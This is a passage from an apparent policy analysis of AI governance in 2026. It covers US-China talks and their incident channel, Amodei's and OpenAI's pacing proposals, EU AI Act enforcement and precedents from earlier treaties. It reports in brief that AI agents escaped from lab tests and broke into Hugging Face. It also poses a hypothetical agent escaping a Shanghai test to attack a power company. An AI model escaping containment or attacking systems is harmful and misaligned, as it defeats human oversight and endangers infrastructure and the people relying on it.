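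China's public position is closer to the second game. Its diplomats say AI must stay under human control and countries should agree on rules, but they suspect the United States of using safety to hold China back. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in September that there was "a growing need, for cooperation". These statements are weak evidence, because a country that is behind could benefit from any rule that slowed the leader. China's reluctance to accept outside evaluation also fits the first game, since a country that planned to cheat would want few inspectors.

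Trump and Xi Jinping made a little progress that month, when they agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate safety efforts. Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, had told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be close to impossible, but that it would help if the two leaders acknowledged that AI poses risks to both countries. Such an acknowledgement would be most useful if lack of trust is the main obstacle, but it will not change much if either government thinks it can win safely.

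### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

Amodei proposed a way around this conflict in his September essay. He wants the United States to slow down in cooperation with other countries while keeping China short of chips. Developers would continue to train models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks a coordinated slowdown could allow time for this without giving up the American lead.

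He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- **Evaluators inside companies.** Each frontier developer would give outside experts the kind of continuing access that its own employees have. They would check safety promises, report incidents and study how the company trains its models as well as the finished products.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult, so they would need help from governments.
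- **Coordination with authoritarian countries.** The United States and its allies would try to reach an agreement with countries such as China, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. Amodei reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that evaluators have begun work, and that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended that the rest of the industry take similar steps. He also outlines an American law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies, limit how fast AI could improve itself, and help to pace the frontier more generally.

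Amodei thinks the time is more useful now than it would have been in 2023, when people first called for a pause. Researchers have plenty to study in today's models, whereas those of 2023 were too weak to act on their own or deceive anyone effectively, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of stronger systems. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

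Amodei's critics disagree about what is wrong with his plan. Elliot Leavy, in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), praises Trump's instincts about the race. The charge in the title would be a strong objection to a unilateral pause, but Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". It is a weaker objection to his plan, which would leave the chip controls in place. Still, the plan's second step could start before China agreed to anything. How much of its lead the United States lost would then depend on how long that step lasted and how well the controls worked.

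In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) doubts that the lead is worth as much as Washington thinks. He agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model may not bring military dominance if the other country has more factories, energy and engineers. Bauschard also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and he questions the assumption that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to give it one.

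The chip controls may also undermine the third step. China has already objected to them, and a government that believes its rival wants to contain it will be slower to trust the rival's safety proposals. Amodei could reply that the controls give China a reason to negotiate, but he isn't offering to relax them in return for an agreement. He wants to keep them in place even while the two countries coordinate.

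Others object to letting Anthropic design the rules at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Amodei's company is currently winning that competition and preparing to sell its shares. He adds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the share sale. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that they have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's proposed law may answer part of this criticism, but Congress would have to pass it first.

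The first evaluations show how much secrecy can limit this kind of access. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic reasonably wanted to protect information that could help other developers, and METR could at least disclose the removals. But a Chinese official would have to trust an American evaluator's conclusions about an American company without seeing the main reasons for them.

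Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan, including three bills on chips that Amodei backs. He agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He objects that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to set a good example, which encourages others to race too, and that the example is still "woefully inadequate". Amodei partly concedes this, writing that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over its competitors' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field.

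### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

OpenAI has put more emphasis on limits. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits and suggested perplexity as a shared measure, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

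A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman developed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, though these could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing.

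Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind. They cite their own September pause, which they say came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). But they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it.

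In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Stephen Downes, a Canadian education researcher, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a little unfair, because a limit that moves only when safeguards improve could still stop a company for years. But until someone sets the first limit, OpenAI can support the principle without changing its plans.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published the company's record on the same measure, which laboratories rarely do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls the measure an excellent research tool but says it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training.

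That gap could affect who benefits from a limit. A company that had reached the limit could keep improving its model through reinforcement learning without breaking the rule, and companies with more chips could do more of this. A limit meant to hold everyone at the same level might therefore preserve some of the American lead, which would make the limit easier for Washington to accept and harder for Beijing.

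OpenAI and Anthropic could adopt a common limit sooner than two governments could, if competition law allowed it. A Chinese laboratory several months behind them would give up nothing by joining, because it could keep improving until it caught up. It would have to keep its promise only then, and Altman and Brockman have not explained what would make it stop.

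## Whether a body could start without the United States and China

The governments behind the 2026 Call could found an international body without waiting for the United States and China, but they would then have to influence foreign developers through their own laws, markets and industries. Or they could leave the hardest questions to those two countries, which agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents.

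A body that started without the United States and China would have few frontier developers in its member countries to regulate. The UN scientific panel estimates that the two countries have about 90% of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers. Other countries share the rest, and some of them, including Britain, France and Japan, did not sign the Call at its launch.

### The European Union's hold on foreign companies

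The EU has the strongest legal power of any of the Call's supporters. Its AI Act covers every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. If a model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, its developer normally has to test it for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's maximum fine would be about $800 million, based on its rate of revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

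The AI Act may soon face its first major case. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after their agents escaped from tests. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research, so the Commission has no power over such tests. If they are right, EU law has much the same gap as the Call, which has no rules for accidents during tests. The argument looks weaker for the Hugging Face break-in, because one of the two models involved was already on the market.

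European law has already had some effect on American companies. In 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out how to comply with the AI Act. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A new international body could build on this by writing a good testing standard, which the Commission could accept as evidence of compliance. The standard would then have legal weight in a market of 450 million people without a new treaty.

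But a company can also leave a market or stay out of it. In 2024 Meta withheld a new image-handling model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Avoiding markets in this way becomes more expensive as more countries require the same tests. The same reasoning is behind the idea of certifying countries and restricting trade with those that aren't certified.

European governments also need American models. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey recount in *Access is Not Safety* that on 2 June 2026 Anthropic gave European organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Claude Mythos 5, which can find flaws in critical software. The US Commerce Department's June order cut them off ten days later, which showed that Washington could respond to a European ban on one American model by withholding others that Europe wanted. President Trump could also use tariffs, which he threatened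 in August 2025 to impose on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies.

### Dutch chip machines

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands, which signed the Call, controls their export. In principle, the Dutch government could block sales to any country that lets developers release untested frontier models.

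The threat to withhold ASML's machines is weaker than it sounds, because chip factories would keep running with the machines they have and the millions of AI chips already in data centres would keep working. Withholding the machines would also hurt Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips, long before it slowed AI laboratories in California. The United States could retaliate quickly, since ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources built in San Diego.

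The Netherlands has already stopped ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China, largely because Washington wanted it to. The Dutch government could still make older machines harder for China to buy or repair, but it has used most of its leverage over China to support American policy.

ASML's position might be more useful for gathering information. The Dutch government could require factories that buy ASML's machines to record each advanced chip they make and where they send it. Inspectors would need such a register under almost any later treaty. TSMC and the US government would still have to tolerate this, but they would find it less threatening than an embargo.

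### Testing and building models together

A coalition could most easily begin with joint testing. Its members' institutes already compare methods, and they could agree to accept one another's results. They could also adopt Amodei's and Altman's proposal for on-site inspectors.

The coalition's weak point is access to American laboratories. An order like the one in June, which covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, could keep a Norwegian or Singaporean evaluator out even if the company wanted the inspection. The coalition would therefore need the US government to allow inspections, even if the United States did not join.

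Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also want mid-sized economies to build frontier models together. They argue that a country such as Sweden, which cannot afford to do this alone, must otherwise choose between depending on foreign models and falling behind. A few countries would start by pooling their chips, electricity, researchers and data, and others could join later. Sweden might contribute low-carbon power and researchers, while its partners supplied larger data centres.

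The partners would rely on distributed training across data centres in several countries, although nobody has demonstrated the newest techniques at the scale of the largest frontier models. They would also be improving a technology that could make AI training harder for inspectors to monitor.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that Europe has only about a tenth as much computing power in operation as the United States, and that pooling would not add any chips. The partnership's models would probably be somewhat behind the best, but they might still be good enough to keep European cyber defences working if Washington cut off access again.

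It is less clear that the partnership would make AI safer. It would add another developer to the race, and the two researchers accept that it would not put safety first by default. But its members could decide how to train and contain their own models, and public officials would gain experience that few people outside the leading companies have.

### What earlier treaties changed among outsiders

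Governments have several times started an institution or banned a weapon without the great powers. The results give some idea of what a coalition on AI could achieve.

Canada and like-minded governments negotiated the landmine ban outside the UN's main disarmament talks, where a single country could block agreement. The ban took effect in 1999 without the United States, Russia or China. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines nearly stopped, and American forces have hardly used them since 1991. The treaty probably helped by making the mines disreputable, though the United States had already stopped exporting them in 1992.

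The stigma against landmines has not stopped Russia from laying them across large parts of Ukraine since 2022. Finland, one of the Call's two sponsors, left the mine ban treaty in January 2026 because it feared Russia. An AI regulator that started without the strongest powers could face the same problem, because members may drop a rule when an outsider who ignores it becomes threatening.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) opened in 2002, also without those three countries. It can prosecute their citizens for crimes committed on a member's territory. After the court issued a warrant for President Vladimir Putin in 2023, he stayed away from a summit in South Africa, a member that would have had a duty to arrest him. The next year he visited Mongolia, another member, which did not arrest him. The warrant slightly restricted his travel but did not end the war in Ukraine.

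The United States has sanctioned judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court over the court's investigations. An AI body that claimed authority over American companies could face similar sanctions, so it might be wiser to let members apply the body's standards under their own laws.

The nuclear weapons ban treaty is the most discouraging precedent. It took effect in 2021 without any of the nine nuclear-armed states, and none of them has given up a weapon because of it. Some investors now avoid companies that make nuclear weapons, but governments can evidently ignore much disapproval when they consider a technology vital to their security. The US and Chinese governments seem to see frontier AI much the same way.

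### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, changed outsiders' behaviour far more. Members stopped importing the chemicals from non-members, then stopped exporting to them, and later restricted imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the same limits. Staying out therefore brought little commercial advantage.

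In 1990 the richer members also agreed to help developing countries pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the trade rules, but together they worked, and every UN member has since joined.

The Montreal Protocol is an imperfect precedent for an AI coalition without the United States, because the United States helped lead the negotiations. The Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. If an AI treaty set the same threshold for computing power, it could not take effect without the United States, which has roughly 75% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. All other countries together, including China, have only about 25%.

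Trade pressure would also work partly against an AI coalition, because its members would need models from the countries outside it. Under the Montreal Protocol, outsiders needed the members' markets and chemicals. The Protocol's offer of money is a better model for AI. A coalition could give poorer countries computing power and trained staff if they adopted its safeguards, though it would be competing with American export packages and China's own organisation.

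### Britain's plans for the G20

Britain wants to avoid choosing between a coalition of willing countries and a deal between the great powers. It did not sign the Call, but it says it will seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The G20's members include the United States, China, the EU and the African Union.

After the financial crisis, G20 leaders set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009 to coordinate rules for banks. The Board is not based on a treaty and cannot order a government to do anything. Members promise to adopt its standards and let one another review their progress, and national regulators turn the standards into binding rules. A similar board for AI could agree on how to test frontier models, and it would not need to send inspectors anywhere.

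The United States is the obvious obstacle. The G20 usually decides by consensus, and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has asked the group not to govern AI. The other members could go ahead without it, as they did in Johannesburg in November 2025, when they adopted a declaration although the United States boycotted the summit. But that declaration put no restriction on the United States, and a British agreement reached in the same way wouldn't either.

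Britain could ask only for a common definition of a serious AI incident. The United States and China need one anyway for the warnings they have promised each other.

### The agreement of September 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI risk, after President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that their experts should talk (The White House, 2024). The governments then held no official dialogue on AI for more than two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls that gap remarkable given how quickly AI was developing.

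Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, at first described a narrow purpose, keeping powerful models away from non-state groups (quoted in Brookings, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported in July that China wanted technical discussions rather than political ones.

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York in September and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry counted this as the first AI dialogue and placed it within the two countries' trade consultations. This is practical because the trade officials already meet often, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt talks about safety.

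After Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two governments published nearly identical texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese text called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and put the next exchange "in November 2026". Both announced a "bilateral communication channel", for "SI incidents" in the American text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one.

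The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese government went on using "AI". The difference probably does not change what the dialogue covers, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. It is still an awkward start for a dialogue that needs common definitions.

Trump and Xi also sounded different in public. On the day of their talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI as it was and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Roytburg concludes that the Trump administration's public position and its private diplomacy do not fully match.

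### What the dialogue covers

Bessent gave the fullest description in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, and to set up a direct channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This agenda is wider than the one he described in May. Testing before release is also one of the 2026 Call's main requests, but Bessent spoke only of exchanging methods, not of requiring their use.

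He acknowledged that "our interests will not always coincide," and neither country promised to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)).

Neither government has said who would staff the incident channel, which incidents the two countries would have to report or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). China's public summary also left out the work on testing and human authority that Bessent expected.

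Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes cites, argues that these gaps could matter within hours. If an AI agent escaped from a test in Shanghai and broke into an American power company, the developer might think it was dealing with a software fault, while American officials would suspect an attack. Chinese officials would have to decide whether to call before they understood what had happened, and the Americans would have to decide whether to believe them. LaRoche thinks the countries need common criteria for when to warn each other and a common understanding of how to respond, so that neither mistakes an accident for an attack.

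### What happened in November

It is unclear whether the promised November round took place as a separate meeting. Two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the governments had not announced a date for it, and neither appears to have announced a separate session since. The Shenzhen meeting may have been the round, or officials may have met quietly or missed the deadline.

The US and Chinese leaders discussed AI at their summit. Trump said afterwards that they favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI.

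Bessent described a more specific result the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says the leaders agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first phrase is much broader because it includes small decisions, such as which sensor to check. AI can make thousands of these a day, and it would be impractical for a person to approve each one.

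Even the narrower promise would extend one from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. By the end of November, neither government had explained how the new understanding would work (Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The new understanding also has little to do with accidents in company laboratories, which prompted the Call. The announcements by Trump and Bessent did not settle how the incident channel would work.

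The two countries continued to compete throughout. Three days before the meeting, the US government tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent told an interviewer that the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Analysts thought the new restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal could strain the friendlier relationship, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

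### Whether the two efforts help each other

Many people who study relations between the two countries want them to cooperate both directly and through wider institutions. Brookings, a Washington think tank that runs an unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that AI governance needs both, with overlapping work (Brookings (2026)). It says mutual interest, not mutual trust, has kept the dialogue going. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua, likewise thinks practical cooperation can exist alongside competition. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to develop a habit of talking before they need it.

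Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, is more cautious. He suggests starting by sharing technical information that isn't sensitive, and warns that distrust could hinder even that.

A narrow deal between two powers can become the basis for a wider one. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, and other countries then won changes to the text. In November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their climate targets together, which made it easier for nearly 200 countries to adopt the Paris Agreement a year later. The incident channel could grow in a similar way. If the two governments agreed on what counts as an incident, other countries could adopt the definition and ask to receive the warnings.

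The American government does not want this. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios welcomed the dialogue but repeated his warning about a drift towards global governance and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". For him, a direct channel is useful partly because it involves only two governments. Both governments could also use it as an excuse, by telling the Call's supporters that they were already dealing with the problem.

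Countries outside the talks also have reason to worry that a deal will be made without them. At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, the United States and four large developing countries, including China, wrote the final deal among themselves. The EU was not in the room, and the full conference only took note of the result. On AI, an agreement to keep powerful models away from dangerous groups could easily become a reason to keep them away from small countries too. Roytburg reports that Pakistan's foreign minister warned the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

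Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's argument supports the same conclusion. If the US and Chinese governments made all the decisions about the most capable models, a country such as Sweden would remain dependent on them even if those decisions were good.

A coalition could be useful to both powers without claiming authority over either. In 1976, following a Swedish proposal, seismologists from East and West began working out how to detect underground nuclear tests. They ran international trials for years before governments agreed to ban all nuclear tests in 1996, and their work became the basis of the ban's monitoring network. The ban has never formally taken effect, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, but the network has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

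Middle powers could do similar work on AI now. They could test power meters and chip registers in their own data centres, define what counts as an incident, and run a warning service for countries that Washington and Beijing might fail to alert. This work would not stop an American or Chinese laboratory from training a dangerous model, but it would shorten the delay if the two governments later wanted an agreement. The nuclear test ban took twenty years to reach after the seismologists began their work.
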